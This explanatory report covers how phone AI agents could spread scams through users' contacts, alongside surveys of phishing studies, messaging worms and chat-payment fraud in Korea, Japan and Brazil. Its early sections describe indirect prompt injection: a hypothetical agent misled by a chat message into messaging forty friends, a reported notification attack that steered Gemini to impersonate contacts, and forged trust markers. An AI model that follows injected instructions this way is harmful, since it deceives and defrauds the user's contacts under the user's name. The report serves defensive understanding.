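# Phone agents and the spread of scams through users' contacts

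## What a phone agent is and how it comes to act under a user's name

A phone agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in a person's apps, either by tapping and typing on the screen or through software connections that the apps provide. It orders food, books rides and, on many phones, answers messages. It works in the user's own accounts, so whatever it sends goes out under the user's name.

Suppose a woman asks her phone agent to find the address of Saturday's dinner and book a taxi there. The address is in a group chat, so the agent reads the chat. One message, sent from an account that a fraudster controls, contains instructions meant for AI systems. The agent treats these instructions as part of its task, so it books the taxi and also sends a link to forty of her friends. The link reaches them in a message from someone they have known for years, while she sees a confirmed booking.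 This example is invented, but phones on sale in late 2026 have agents that can read incoming messages and send new ones.

### The agent's loop

At the centre of a phone agent is a large language model, a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces more text. The model cannot press a button by itself. A second program asks it for the next action, carries that action out and shows it the result. Google's *Android Computer Control*, a guide for developers, covers the framework through which preloaded assistants such as Google's Gemini operate other apps. Applied to the taxi errand, the cycle runs like this:

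1. The assistant requests a session for up to six apps, and Android asks the user for permission.
2. Android opens the chat app on a virtual display, a second screen in the background, and the assistant takes a screenshot of it.
3. The model works out from the screenshot what to do next, for example to scroll up to Thursday's messages.
4. The assistant simulates the swipe, tap or typing that the model chose.
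5. The app changes, the assistant takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or the assistant hands control back to the user.

Other agents use data instead of screenshots. Apple's developer talk *Secure your app* (2026) describes a design in which the model names a function to run, a program runs it, and the output goes back to the model for the next round. In both designs, what the agent sees is added to the material the model uses to choose its next action, so a stranger's message read in the second round can still influence what the agent does in the eighth.

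Some agents also carry information from one task to the next. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs continuously on its owner's computer or in the cloud. The agent keeps recent conversations and long-term preferences in a memory that it consults later. Harmful text that gets into this memory can keep affecting the agent's behaviour after the original message is gone.

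### Five ways into a user's chats

How much damage a misled agent could do depends on how it reaches the user's messages.

| Route | What the agent can read | Whom it can write to | What the recipient sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to read the screen and simulate touches | Whatever the open app displays, including older chats if the agent scrolls | Anyone the user could write to in that app | An ordinary message from the user |
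| Accessibility service | The same, plus labels and text that the screen does not show | Anyone the user could write to in that app | An ordinary message from the user |
| Official app interface | What the app's developer makes available | People and groups that the app's functions cover | An ordinary message from the user |
| Gateway linked to a messaging account | Messages that arrive on the linked account | Anyone that account can reach | A message from the linked account, which may be the user's own |
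| Browser logged in to a web messenger | Chats that the web page displays | Anyone the user could write to there | An ordinary message from the user |

Of these, screen permission gives the agent the broadest access to an app it may open, because the app's developer need not write any code for it. The news site 9to5Google found the permission in a test version of Android, described there as letting an assistant "see and interact with other apps' screen content", even in the background. The user can allow this always, each time or never. Google narrows the permission with a list. Siddiqui (2026) found in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* that Gemini can automate an app only if the app's name and signing certificate match an entry that Google sends to the phone.

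Android's accessibility service helps people who cannot use a screen in the usual way by giving assistive software a structured description of everything in an app's interface. Agent developers have adopted it because it is more efficient and more reliable than screenshots alone, according to *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026), a study of two such agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use. The description can include text that the app never draws on the screen, so an agent can read text that its user cannot see.

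With an official interface, the app's developer publishes functions that an assistant may call. *Messages*, Apple's documentation for messaging apps, includes functions to draft, send, edit and unsend a message and to mark one as read or unread. An app that supports any of these has to support them all. One of Apple's sample commands sends a question to a group. Android's counterpart is AppFunctions, which Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* presents as an alternative to operating the screen. An interface like this can tightly restrict an assistant's ability to read messages without restricting its ability to send them.

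A gateway is a program that keeps a standing connection to one or more messaging accounts and passes incoming messages to the agent. OpenClaw works this way, and Wang and colleagues list WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat and the workplace app Feishu among its channels. The agent does not need to run on the phone, and an incoming message can set it to work without a request from the owner, if the gateway's access controls allow it. Replies carry the owner's name if the owner has linked a personal account. When the agent has its own account, recipients at least see an unfamiliar sender.

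The browser route also works from a computer, since many messengers have a web version. An agent that controls a browser where the user is logged in can read and type messages there. Google offers a separate product, Gemini Agent, for tasks in a live web browser.

Recipients can't tell from any of these routes alone that software wrote the message. Google's instructions for sending WhatsApp and text messages through Gemini don't mention a label that would show this, and neither does Apple's documentation for messaging apps. The writing style may not reveal the agent either, since Apple (2026) advertises that its assistant, Siri, can match the tone and punctuation a user normally uses with each recipient. This is convenient for honest messages, but it would also remove one sign that might help a friend notice a false one.

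### Prompt injection

Ordinary software keeps its instructions, which are code, separate from the material it handles. A messaging app displays whatever a stranger writes, but barring a programming error, nothing in that text can make the app send a message.

A language model has no such division. It receives the developer's standing rules, the user's request and everything the agent has read along the way as one stream of text, and produces its next action from all of it. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in content that an AI system reads, which the system then follows as if its user had given them. Researchers call it indirect when the instructions arrive through a web page, message or document that someone else controls, and this is the form that matters for phone agents. Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* warns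 users about prompt injection and lists an agent sending communications through an app's chat functions as one possible result.

Apple's engineers recommend marking untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from the rest, a technique called spotlighting. They describe its protection as only probabilistic, because the marks are also text and an attacker can write an injection that cancels them. Wang and colleagues describe injections that imitate such markers so that the model treats an outsider's words as the user's.

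Ignoring all instructions in outside content would not work either. In the dinner errand, the agent had to use an address from a friend's message to direct the taxi. Another user might ask the agent to do whatever her sister requested in her last message. The model then has to judge, largely from the wording, whether a passage is information, a request the user would want carried out, or an attempt to control the agent. Deivasigamani and colleagues argue that an agent should also track which app and which part of the screen each piece of text came from before using it. They say current mobile agent frameworks fail to enforce these boundaries. Apple's engineers call the problem "an active research area".

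Apple distinguishes two effects of a successful injection. In action poisoning, the agent does something the user never requested, such as sending forty messages while handling a taxi request. In data poisoning, the user did request the action, but the attacker changes its details. Apple's example is a message intended for the user's mother that goes to the attacker instead. An attacker could also keep the recipients and change the content, so that friends receive a link instead of an address. This may be harder for the user to catch, because she expects a message to go out.

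The talk also cites the programmer Simon Willison, who has argued that users are in most danger when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. A single messaging app on a phone can provide all three, because it holds private conversations, anyone with the user's number may be able to write to it, and it can send messages.

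The danger extends to consumer products. *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the security company SafeBreach found that a crafted notification from a chat app could steer Gemini on Android. The attacker needed no malicious app on the victim's phone. The notification could make Gemini impersonate trusted contacts, trigger connected tools and alter its own long-term memory. Google had fixed the flaw on its servers by the time SafeBreach published in June 2026, and SafeBreach found no evidence that anyone had used it against real users.

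### Broadcasts and chains

A bad message can spread in two ways. In a broadcast, one account writes to many of its contacts, say forty, and the spread stops there. In a chain, some recipients become senders themselves. If each sender writes to forty friends and two of them become senders, three rounds of sending involve seven accounts and 280 messages, assuming that no two people share a friend. The average number of new senders that each account produces is called the reproduction number. It is two in this example, and the chain dies out when it is below one.

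A broadcast needs only one misled agent. It may not need an attacker, since agents also malfunction, and Google warns that Gemini may follow instructions incorrectly or tap the wrong button. A chain has to capture a new account at every link. This can happen when a person falls for the scam and gives up control of an account, which requires no AI, or when the recipient's own agent reads the message and passes it on. A broadcast is limited by the size of the user's contact list, while a chain that runs from agent to agent is limited by how many of those contacts have an agent that can both read and send messages.

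### Which agents can send messages in late 2026

Google's Gemini can message people in several ways. It can send WhatsApp messages and place WhatsApp calls to the user's contacts, but it cannot read WhatsApp chat history. According to Google's *Send messages with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, it can also send texts through the phone's default messaging app, though it cannot create or message group chats that way. Gemini can partly get around both restrictions by using notifications. Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* lists sample commands for reading new WhatsApp messages and Instagram direct messages, and for replying to a project group. Google was still releasing this feature gradually when it wrote the page, but none of these help pages is dated. With these tools, Gemini would have to text forty friends one by one, but it could reach everyone in a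 group with a single reply if a message from that group had just arrived.

Screen automation is newer and mostly concerns shopping and transport. It began in March 2026 with six apps, on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones and later on Google's Pixel 10. By 12 November, the list Siddiqui found had grown to 114 apps, with 20 more in testing. The list includes the workplace messengers Slack and Microsoft Teams. Automation may not work yet in every listed app, and Siddiqui found that it did not work in Microsoft's Word and Outlook. Google excludes apps that Gemini already reaches through a direct connection, such as WhatsApp. In November, Google extended the feature to adults in the UK, India and Japan who have a Pixel 10, Pixel 11 or Galaxy S26 (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*). Google says Gemini is meant to ask for confirmation before it sends a communication, such as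 a message to a driver.

Apple announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant, on 8 June 2026. It reached the public with iOS 27 in mid-September (Christoffel, 2026, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*). Siri AI can search the user's messages and emails, draw on what is on the screen and take actions across apps. It can also compose, edit and send messages, and Apple has shown developers how to let it do so without opening the messaging app. A preview for developers in early November lets any app offer its content and actions to Siri AI in the test version of iOS 27.3 (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Siri AI Open to "All" Developers*). When it announced Siri AI, Apple excluded iPhones in the EU from the initial release and said that the assistant would not be available in China while it worked through regulatory requirements.

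ByteDance released its Doubao Phone Assistant in China on 1 December 2025 on the Nubia M153, a ZTE phone then available only to developers and industry professionals. Its advertised abilities included replying to messages. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reported that the assistant held INJECT_EVENTS, a system permission normally reserved for the phone maker's own components, which let it read the screen and simulate touches. WeChat soon began logging out people who used the assistant. ByteDance's team said that the assistant used the permission only with the user's explicit consent and would not make payments or confirm the user's identity.

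OpenClaw, public since November 2025, connects to the user's accounts without going through a phone maker. The user decides which messengers to connect and can add skills written by strangers. By the time of Wang and colleagues' May 2026 survey, more than 330,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub.

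## How scams spread from one account to its contacts

Fraudsters were reaching people through their friends' accounts long before phones had agents, because recipients are more likely to open a link or enter a password when they know the sender. Researchers have measured this effect in an experiment and in records of real attacks, and security companies have tracked several scams that spread from victims to their contacts.

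### What a known sender is worth

In April 2005, researchers at Indiana University carried out a harmless phishing attack on students aged 18 to 24. Phishing means posing as someone trustworthy to obtain passwords or other sensitive information. Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) described the experiment in the preprint *Social Phishing*. The final version came out in 2007, according to Indiana University's *Social Phishing* page.

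The team first recorded friendships that students had made public on social networking sites. It then sent 487 students an email that appeared to come from one of their friends. The researchers forged the friend's address without breaking into anyone's account. A control group of 94 students received the same message from an invented person with a university address. The link in the email led to a website outside the university that asked for their university username and password. An attempt counted as a success only if the university's login service confirmed that the username and password were valid. The researchers did not store the passwords.

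Of the students who got a message that appeared to come from a friend, 349 (72%) gave up a valid password, compared with 15 (16%) of those who got one from a stranger. The gap was widest among science students, where 77 of 96 fell for the supposed friend's message and none of 17 fell for the stranger's. The first twelve hours accounted for 70% of the successful logins.

Many students overlooked warning signs. The web address did not belong to the university, and anyone who logged in saw a false notice that the server was overloaded. Some students came back and entered their password more than 80 times. In a further test, a programming error produced emails that named the recipient as the original sender and greeted them by someone else's name. Even so, 139 of 260 recipients (53%) entered their passwords.

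The 72% figure comes from one campus, one age group and one kind of message, and it is more than twenty years old. Many participants did not know that an email address could be forged, and thought the researchers had hacked their accounts. People may be more suspicious today. But the comparison may understate the value of a friend's name, because the "stranger" had a university address and was not a complete outsider. The control group was also small, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%.

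Jagatic and colleagues let participants in their experiment comment anonymously on a blog, and no one who posted there admitted to having been fooled. The researchers concluded that surveys probably underestimate how often phishing works.

Real attackers have much less success per message. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) examined 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organisations between April and October 2018. It looked for lateral phishing, in which an attacker takes over an employee's account and sends phishing emails from it, and found 154 hijacked accounts at 33 organisations. Of the randomly chosen organisations, 14% had at least one incident in the seven months.

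The researchers then looked for colleagues who had received a phishing email and whose own accounts soon sent similar ones. By this measure, 17 of the 154 attackers (11%) captured at least one more account, and together they captured at least 23. That is about 0.15 new accounts per hijacked account, far below the reproduction number of one that a chain needs to keep going. The median successful attacker captured one new account for every 542 colleagues contacted, and the most efficient captured one for every 26.

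These figures are probably too low. More than half of the roughly 101,000 recipients were outside the hijacked account's organisation, where the researchers usually could not see what happened. They also could not count a hijacked account if the attacker never sent phishing emails from it.

Still, the gap between 72% and one in 542 is too large for undercounting alone to explain. The Indiana team counted everyone who entered a password, while Ho and colleagues counted only accounts that later sent phishing emails. Also, all the Indiana emails appeared to come from a friend. In the company data, 63 of the 154 attackers wrote mostly to people with no close connection to the account, and only 44 wrote to at least a third of the people the account's owner had recently emailed.

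The attackers in the company accounts also made little use of what they could read there. Only 7% of the incidents included a message with details specific to the recipient or organisation, and three of 180 addressed recipients by name. Ho and colleagues suggest that personalising hundreds of emails did not seem worth the effort. That was in 2018, and a language model can now do this work for very little money.

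Some attackers tried to reduce suspicion. They hid the recipients from one another, which made it harder for one to warn the rest. In one case, the attacker answered people who asked whether the email was genuine, then deleted the traces from the account owner's mailbox.

Both studies concern email. For messaging apps, security companies have published counts of infected devices and blocked files. These counts give an idea of scale but do not measure what share of people fall for a message from a friend.

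### FluBot and the steps of a messaging worm

A messaging worm is malware or a scam that uses each victim's account or device to send itself to that victim's contacts. The idea is old: Jagatic and colleagues compared their experiment to the ILOVEYOU virus, which spread through email address books. FluBot, which infected Android phones from late 2020 to May 2022, did much the same with text messages. Segura and Govers (2022), in *Flubot*, traced its development, and Help Net Security's *FluBot takedown* described what it asked of its victims. An infection went as follows:

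1. A text message about a parcel or a voicemail led the recipient to a fake website.
2. The recipient installed an app from the site and gave it permission to use Android's accessibility service.
3. The app placed false login pages over banking apps to steal passwords, and copied the phone's contact numbers to the criminals' servers.
4. The servers assigned the phone a message and numbers to send it to, and the phone sent the texts.
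5. Some of the new recipients installed the app, and their phones began sending too.

Some phone agents rely on the same accessibility service.

Unlike a pure messaging worm, FluBot made each infected phone text numbers that the criminals had stolen from other infected phones, according to Segura and Govers. Most recipients would therefore have seen an unfamiliar number. News coverage of the police operation was less specific and described infected phones as texting their owners' contacts. The malware also blocked the numbers it texted so that victims could not contact one another. FluBot relied on sending a very large number of messages and on a believable subject, since many people are expecting a parcel.

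Its developers briefly tried to exploit existing conversations. A version from January 2022 could intercept incoming notifications and automatically reply with text from the criminals' servers. A person who had just written to a friend could receive a malicious message as the answer. The developers removed the function in the next version. Phone agents now on sale can also reply from notifications, though for legitimate purposes.

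In Finland, telecom operators and the national cyber security centre used filtering to stop new FluBot infections while the criminals' servers were still running, according to NCSC-FI's *Alert concerning the Android malware FluBot removed*. The Dutch police then disabled the servers in May 2022. Europol coordinated the wider investigation, according to Garda's *Takedown of SMS-based FluBot Spyware Infecting Android Phones* (2022). The Dutch police said they had disconnected ten thousand victims and prevented more than 6.5 million spam texts, SUCH TV reported. According to fedpol, the Swiss federal police, the texts affected several million phone users worldwide. Segura and Govers put the number of infected devices only in the thousands, which suggests that a small share of recipients installed the app.

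### The WhatsApp malware in Brazil

A campaign that began in Brazil on 29 September 2025 spread malware that Trend Micro's *Self-Propagating Malware Spreading Via WhatsApp, Targets Brazilian Users* (2025) calls SORVEPOTEL. Recipients got a WhatsApp message from a friend or colleague with a compressed file attached that looked like a receipt, a budget or something similar. The message asked them to open the file on a computer, because the malware ran only on Windows.

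Once the recipient opened the file, the malware checked whether the computer's browser was logged in to WhatsApp Web. If it was, the malware took control of the browser and sent the same file to all of the victim's contacts and groups. It did not need the victim's password or access to the phone. The malware also installed a program that researchers named Maverick, which steals from online bank accounts. An AI agent that works in a browser logged in to WhatsApp Web can also message all of the user's contacts and groups.

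Security companies measured the outbreak in different ways:

| Company | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro | Cases detected by early October 2025 | 477, of which 457 were in Brazil |
| Sophos | Computers on which the first stage of the malware had run | More than 1,000, at over 400 customers |
| Kaspersky | Infection attempts blocked in Brazil in the first ten days of October | 62,000 |

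The last figure, from *Maverick* on Kaspersky's Securelist, is the largest because it counts attempts that failed. One hijacked account with several hundred contacts could produce hundreds of attempts, so the number of computers that passed the malware on may have been much smaller. Sophos' *WhatsApp Worm Targets Brazilian Banking Customers* reports that only five infections included the browser automation tool that sends the messages. Sophos' software may have interrupted some of the other infections, and the criminals' servers released the later stages of the malware only to computers that passed certain checks.

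WhatsApp's rules against spam partly limited the spread. Writing to every contact at once is conspicuous, and Trend Micro found that hijacked accounts were often suspended or banned. By then, however, the malware had already sent its messages, and the account's owner lost access because of them.

The scams continued after the bans. Trend Micro's *Unraveling Water Saci's New Multi-Format, AI-Enhanced Attacks Propagated via WhatsApp* analyses a later wave in which the criminals used more types of file and rewrote the sending program in another programming language. The new program worked with more browsers and handled errors better. Trend Micro thinks they may have used a language model to convert it, though its evidence is the style and features of the code.

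Other criminals took up the method. Cowie's *WhatsApp compromise leads to Astaroth deployment* describes a separate Brazilian campaign that Sophos first observed on 24 September 2025, five days before SORVEPOTEL appeared. It delivered Astaroth, an established program for stealing banking details. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing research by the security company Acronis, reported that by January 2026 Astaroth had its own WhatsApp module, which collected the victim's contacts and sent each of them a malicious file. SecurityBrief Asia reported that the module also counted delivered and failed messages and measured its sending speed. The criminals could therefore see how many contacts each hijacked account reached, which outside researchers mostly cannot.

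TCLBANKER appeared in May 2026, and Elastic Security Labs' *TCLBANKER* assesses it as a major update of SORVEPOTEL and Maverick. It targets 59 Brazilian financial services and spreads through both Outlook email and WhatsApp, so it can reach a victim's work contacts as well as friends and family. ThaiCERT's *Warning* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, points out that messages from trusted accounts also get past spam filters more easily.

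The method is also used outside Brazil. *Golpe no WhatsApp invade e espiona PCs com Windows* (Ferraz, 2026) describes a campaign that started on 22 June 2026 and used hijacked WhatsApp accounts to send files disguised as financial documents. About 80% of the known cases were in Malaysia, with others in Brazil, the UK, India and seven more countries. The files installed a legitimate remote-management program that the criminals had set up to give them control of the computer. Because the program is not malware, it is harder for antivirus software to detect.

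### Account takeover through linked devices

An attacker can also take over an account without putting malware on the victim's devices. WhatsApp lets people use one account on several devices, such as a phone and a computer. In December 2025, the security company Gen reported on a scam that uses this feature to take over accounts (FutureFive New Zealand, *‘GhostPairing’ scam turns WhatsApp linking into spy tool*, 2025).

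Gen's *GhostPairing Attacks* describes a scam in which the victim receives a short message from a contact with a link to a supposed photo. The link opens a fake Facebook page that asks the victim to confirm their identity. To do so, the victim enters a code in WhatsApp, which approves the attacker's browser as an additional device. WhatsApp works as designed throughout, since the account's owner approved the device.

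The attacker can then read past conversations copied to the new device, follow new ones as they arrive, and write to people and groups as the victim. Gen warns that stolen photos and voice notes can also be used later for impersonation and fraud. Because the victim's phone still works normally, the victim may not notice as quickly as in the many other takeovers that lock the owner out. The attacker keeps access until someone removes the unfamiliar device in WhatsApp's settings.

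Some people who receive the victim's messages complete the same steps, and their accounts then send the scam to their own contacts. Gen first saw the scam in Czechia and found signs that criminals were using a ready-made kit, which they could adapt to another country by translating the text. Gen doesn't say how many victims there were, so GhostPairing's reproduction number is unknown. To stop the spread sooner, Gen suggests that platforms automatically disconnect an account's recently linked devices after confirming that the account is sending spam.

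The attacker has nearly the same access through the hidden browser as an agent whose owner has connected it to a web messenger, except that the agent's owner knows about the connection.

### WeWorm

On 8 September 2026, the security company Calif published a worm that spreads without any action by its victims. Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) demonstrates the attack with three phones. The researchers used a Google Pixel 10a to call an iPhone 17e through WeChat, the Chinese app that combines messaging with payments and many other services. They took over the iPhone's WeChat account while the phone was still ringing, then used the iPhone to call another Pixel 10a and took over its account in the same way.

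WeWorm exploited a programming error in WeChat's voice-call code. The researchers used AI to find the error and to help write the attack, but the worm did not use AI to spread from phone to phone. It also did not involve a phone agent or prompt injection.

The attacker had to call from an account on the victim's friend list. Calif argues that this offers little protection, because an attacker can first compromise one of the victim's friends. A worm would meet the requirement automatically, since it always calls from the account of someone the next victim has already accepted. The takeover could succeed whether the victim answered the call or let it ring. Declining the call stopped that attempt, but an attacker could try again while the victim was asleep.

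An attacker who captured an account could read and send messages and make calls. WeWorm alone did not give control of the whole phone, which would have required further flaws in Android or iOS. Calif wrote that attackers could have compromised more than a billion phones or accounts. eSecurity Planet's *AI-Assisted WeChat Worm Put 1 Billion Accounts at Potential Risk* (2026) notes that this is a theoretical estimate. It is based on WeChat's size, and a laboratory test on three phones cannot show how many accounts a worm would reach before Tencent, WeChat's owner, reacted.

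Calif says that its team, working with AI, needed about two days to find the error and write the first working attack, and one more week to build the worm. The company, which sells security research of this kind, estimates that a similar project used to take a larger team months. Its timeline shows a somewhat longer period of just under three weeks. Its engineers learned of the error on 23 July, had a working attack on Android on 30 July and one on iPhones on 2 August, and finished the worm on 11 August. Their WeChat accounts were banned for several days in July.

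Calif reported the error to Tencent on 24 July. Tencent released corrected versions of the app on 21 August, and by 28 August Calif had confirmed that a change on Tencent's servers protected all users, including those who had not updated. eSecurity Planet reported that Tencent told *The New York Times* it had no reason to believe the flaw had affected any users.

### What the recipient had to do

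Apart from WeWorm, every one of these attacks depended on a person taking at least two steps.

| Case | Sender the recipient saw | What the recipient had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana experiment | A friend, or a stranger in the control group | Open a link and enter a password |
| Hijacked company email | A colleague, a business contact or a stranger | In most cases, open a link and enter a password |
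| FluBot | Usually an unknown number | Open a link, install an app and grant it a permission |
| SORVEPOTEL | A WhatsApp contact | Download a file and open it on a Windows computer |
| GhostPairing | A WhatsApp contact | Open a link, enter a phone number and approve a new device |
| WeWorm | A WeChat friend | Nothing, unless the recipient declined the call |

At each step, people can notice that something is wrong, and many do. Several recipients in the Indiana experiment contacted the friend named as the sender, and those friends assumed that their own computers had a virus. Employees reported most of the phishing emails that Ho and colleagues studied. A scam that asks people to open a file on a computer also can't work on people who have only a phone with them.

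An agent could take some of these steps, such as opening a link, while its user is looking at something else. The attacker then has to mislead the agent, as SafeBreach did with its crafted notification for Gemini, and a suspicious user may never see the message. Tencent could block the route WeWorm used by correcting one error in its own code, but prompt injection has no comparable fix so far.

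## Fraud in super-apps that join chat and payment

A fraudster who controls someone's account can ask that person's friends for money. In a super-app, which joins chat, payments and many other services under a single account, the friends can read the request and pay it in the same place. WeChat is the best-known example, and Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, describes it as essential for communicating with anyone in China.

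### From the message to the payment

Someone who receives a request for money by email has to open a banking app, enter the account details and check the recipient's name before paying, which leaves a little time to think. In a super-app, the payment button is in the chat, close to a friend's name and photo. The screen looks the same as it would if the friend were really asking to split a restaurant bill. If the fraudster has hijacked the friend's account, the payment may even show the friend's name.

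The money also arrives almost at once. Pix, the Brazilian central bank's instant payment system, completes a transfer in seconds, so a fraudster can move the money on before the victim reaches the friend by phone.

Group chats can make a false request more believable. If one member promises to help, others may assume that they have checked the story. But a group can also end a scam early, because a member who phones the account's owner can warn everyone else.

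Joining chat and payment may also help prevent fraud, because the same company may be able to see both a suspicious message and the transfer that follows, and could hold the transfer back.

Published loss figures from South Korea and Brazil show how often people pay when a message seems to come from someone they know. The figures don't separate payments made inside a chat app from payments made elsewhere, so they can't show how much combining chat and payment adds to losses. The criminals in these cases hijacked or imitated accounts, and no AI agent was involved.

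### Messenger phishing in South Korea

KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messenger, lets users send money as well as messages. The country's Financial Supervisory Service calls it messenger phishing when a criminal poses as a relative or acquaintance in a chat and asks for money or personal details. The criminal may hijack a real account or write from a new number.

Song's *"Mom, my phone is broken"... Messenger phishing damage increased by 165%* describes a man who received a text from someone posing as his daughter and asking for help with an insurance claim for a damaged phone. He sent his resident registration number and bank account number, and installed an app as the impostor asked. The fraudster used the app to take 6.25 million won from his account. A broken phone is a useful story for an impostor because it explains both the unfamiliar number and why the "daughter" can't take a call.

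From January to September 2020, the regulator recorded 6,799 cases of messenger phishing and losses of 29.7 billion won, or about 4.4 million won per case. KakaoTalk was the most common channel, according to Asia Economy's *"Mother-in-law, please urgently transfer money"... Family impersonation 'Messenger Phishing' on the rise*. Losses rose to 99.1 billion won in 2021 (roughly $85 million at the time), up 61.8 billion from 2020, according to Na's *"My Daughter Said Her Phone Broke..." Warning for Messenger Phishing*. People aged 50 and over bore more than 90% of the losses in the first half of 2021, according to Park's *Access via KakaoTalk... Messenger Phishing Losses Surge 165% in First Half*.

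The regulator advised people to refuse any request for money or personal information in a chat. Losses in the first half of 2022 were 41.6 billion won, according to Song, in *Financial Supervisory Service Issues Alert on Messenger Phishing Impersonating Family and Friends*. That is a slightly slower pace than in 2021, which may reflect the advice, a change in criminals' methods, or both. By September 2025, fraudsters posing as prosecutors, regulators and other institutions accounted for 76% of voice phishing, the wider category of phone fraud, according to Financial News' *'Impersonating Institutions Voice Phishing'* (2025).

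More recent measures place greater responsibility on financial companies. In August 2025, the Financial Services Commission (FSC, 2025) announced that these companies would have to set up specialised anti-fraud units. It also planned to revise the law on refunds for victims.

### Hijacked LINE accounts in Japan

LINE is Japan's most widely used messenger. PayPay, a payment app from the same corporate group, lets people send each other money. Yamaguchi Prefectural Police's *アカウント乗っ取り事案が多発！！金銭的被害も確認* (2026) is a public warning about a scam that uses both. It starts with a LINE message from a friend whose account a criminal already controls:

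1. The message asks the recipient to vote in a contest and includes a link.
2. The link leads to a fake login page, where the recipient enters a phone number, a password and a confirmation code.
3. The criminal uses these details to take over the recipient's LINE account. Some victims then receive instructions to delete and reinstall LINE, which logs them out.
4. The criminal writes to the new victim's friends. Some get the same request to vote, while others get a request for money.

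In the police's example, the supposed friend claims to have reached a limit on PayPay transfers, asks for ¥30,000 and promises to pay it back the next morning. The amount is small enough for many people to lend without phoning to check. The criminal can use one hijacked account to take over another, and can collect money through any of them.

The Yamaguchi police know of several account takeovers that led to PayPay fraud in their prefecture, but give no total. Hokkaido Police's *LINEアカウントの乗っ取りが相次いでいます！* describes the same method at the other end of the country.

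In an older attack of this kind, LINE began receiving reports in February 2020 of messages that account owners had not sent. It counted 4,225 misused accounts: 4,073 in Japan, 81 in Taiwan, two in Thailand and 69 elsewhere. LINE was still investigating how many other accounts attackers had fully hijacked. As in the GhostPairing scam, owners of the misused accounts could still use them as usual, so they might notice nothing until a friend asked about a message. The owner of a misled phone agent could also be unaware of the messages it sends.

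Both police forces recommend turning off the LINE setting that allows logins from other devices. This is a strong defence if the criminal needs to log in from a separate device, but it wouldn't stop an agent on the owner's phone. The Hokkaido police also tell victims to warn people by phone, since friends have no reason to believe a warning from an account that was just used to deceive them.

### WhatsApp and Pix in Brazil

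In Brazil, the request for money usually arrives in WhatsApp and the victim pays through a bank's app. The government portal gov.br described a common form of the scam in 2022. The fraudster poses as customer service for a company the victim uses and asks for a security code, which WhatsApp sent because the fraudster is trying to register the victim's account on another phone. Once the victim hands over the code, the fraudster can write to the victim's contacts and ask for loans. WhatsApp's two-step verification adds a PIN that the fraudster would also need.

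Brazil's banking federation, Febraban, ranked the WhatsApp scam first among bank frauds, with 153,000 complaints, according to Estado de Minas. DeFato Online dates the figure to 2024. The pollster Datafolha and the Brazilian Forum on Public Security estimated from a survey that Pix and fake-bill scams of all kinds cost Brazilians R$25.5 billion in 12 months, O Popular reported. How much of that came from impersonating friends on WhatsApp is unknown.

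Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2026) lists the many safeguards that the central bank has added to Pix. Since November 2024, a device that the customer hasn't registered can send at most R$200 at a time and R$1,000 a day. This limits how much a thief can send with a stolen bank login. It doesn't protect someone who is tricked into sending money to help a friend, because that person pays from their own registered phone.

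Warnings are better suited to the problem. Some banks show an alert before a payment if the recipient is new or has a record of fraud, or if the amount is unusually large. The recipient's bank can also hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours while it investigates.

If the money has already gone, the victim can ask for it back through the Special Return Mechanism, known as MED. In 2025, it recovered an average of only 9.3% of the money that people contested, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025). Banks could freeze money only in the first account that received it, and fraudsters quickly split it among others. A new version, MED 2.0, follows the money further:

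1. The victim reports the payment and the victim's bank opens a recovery case.
2. The central bank's system traces later transfers and picks out those most likely to have carried the stolen money.
3. The receiving banks freeze what is left in those accounts and have up to seven days to decide whether each transfer was part of the fraud.
4. If the confirmed transfers form an unbroken chain from the victim, the system requests refunds from one account after another until it has recovered the loss or run out of accounts.

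In the central bank's worked example, a victim loses 1,000 reais and the first account is empty. The victim still gets all the money back, because 200, 50 and 750 reais are recovered from three later accounts. Real cases may go less well, because MED 2.0 can only return money that is still in an account when the bank freezes it. According to Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2026), banks had to use MED 2.0 from 2 February 2026, and the deeper tracing was due to start on 11 May. The recovery rate of 9.3% therefore comes from the old system.

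Fraudsters also abuse the refunds. In one scam that O Popular describes, a criminal sends someone money, claims it was a mistake and asks for it back. After the person returns it, the criminal files a fraud claim through MED and receives the money a second time. Coimbra (2026) reports in *Pix* that new rules in September 2026 made fraudulent transfers easier to contest and gave people longer to dispute improper refunds.

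### What an agent could do, and where a person is still needed

An agent with access to a user's chats could do all the reading and writing these scams require. It could see from past conversations who has lent the user money, write to those people in the user's usual tone, and answer when they ask what happened. The criminals in the Japanese and Brazilian cases had to take over an account first, while an agent already has access.

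An agent that operates the screen could often also prepare a payment by opening the payment page and filling in the recipient and the amount. Sacks describes a study by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute of six Chinese smartphones with AI agents. The researchers found that the agents used accessibility permissions that exposed bank card passwords and chat logs. Some phones left these permissions on after the agent finished its task.

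The final approval is harder to automate. A contactless Pix payment, for example, requires a fingerprint, a face scan or a password. Software can't supply the user's face, but it could type a password that it had seen or that the user had given it.

Some payments need no approval when they are made. With Pix Automático, the user authorises a company once, and the company can collect regular payments even if the amount varies. Only businesses can receive money this way, and the user gets a notification before each payment. Pix also allows automatic transfers under rules the user has set, but only between accounts that belong to the same person. An agent with access to both functions would therefore have no simple way to send money to a stranger without the user noticing.

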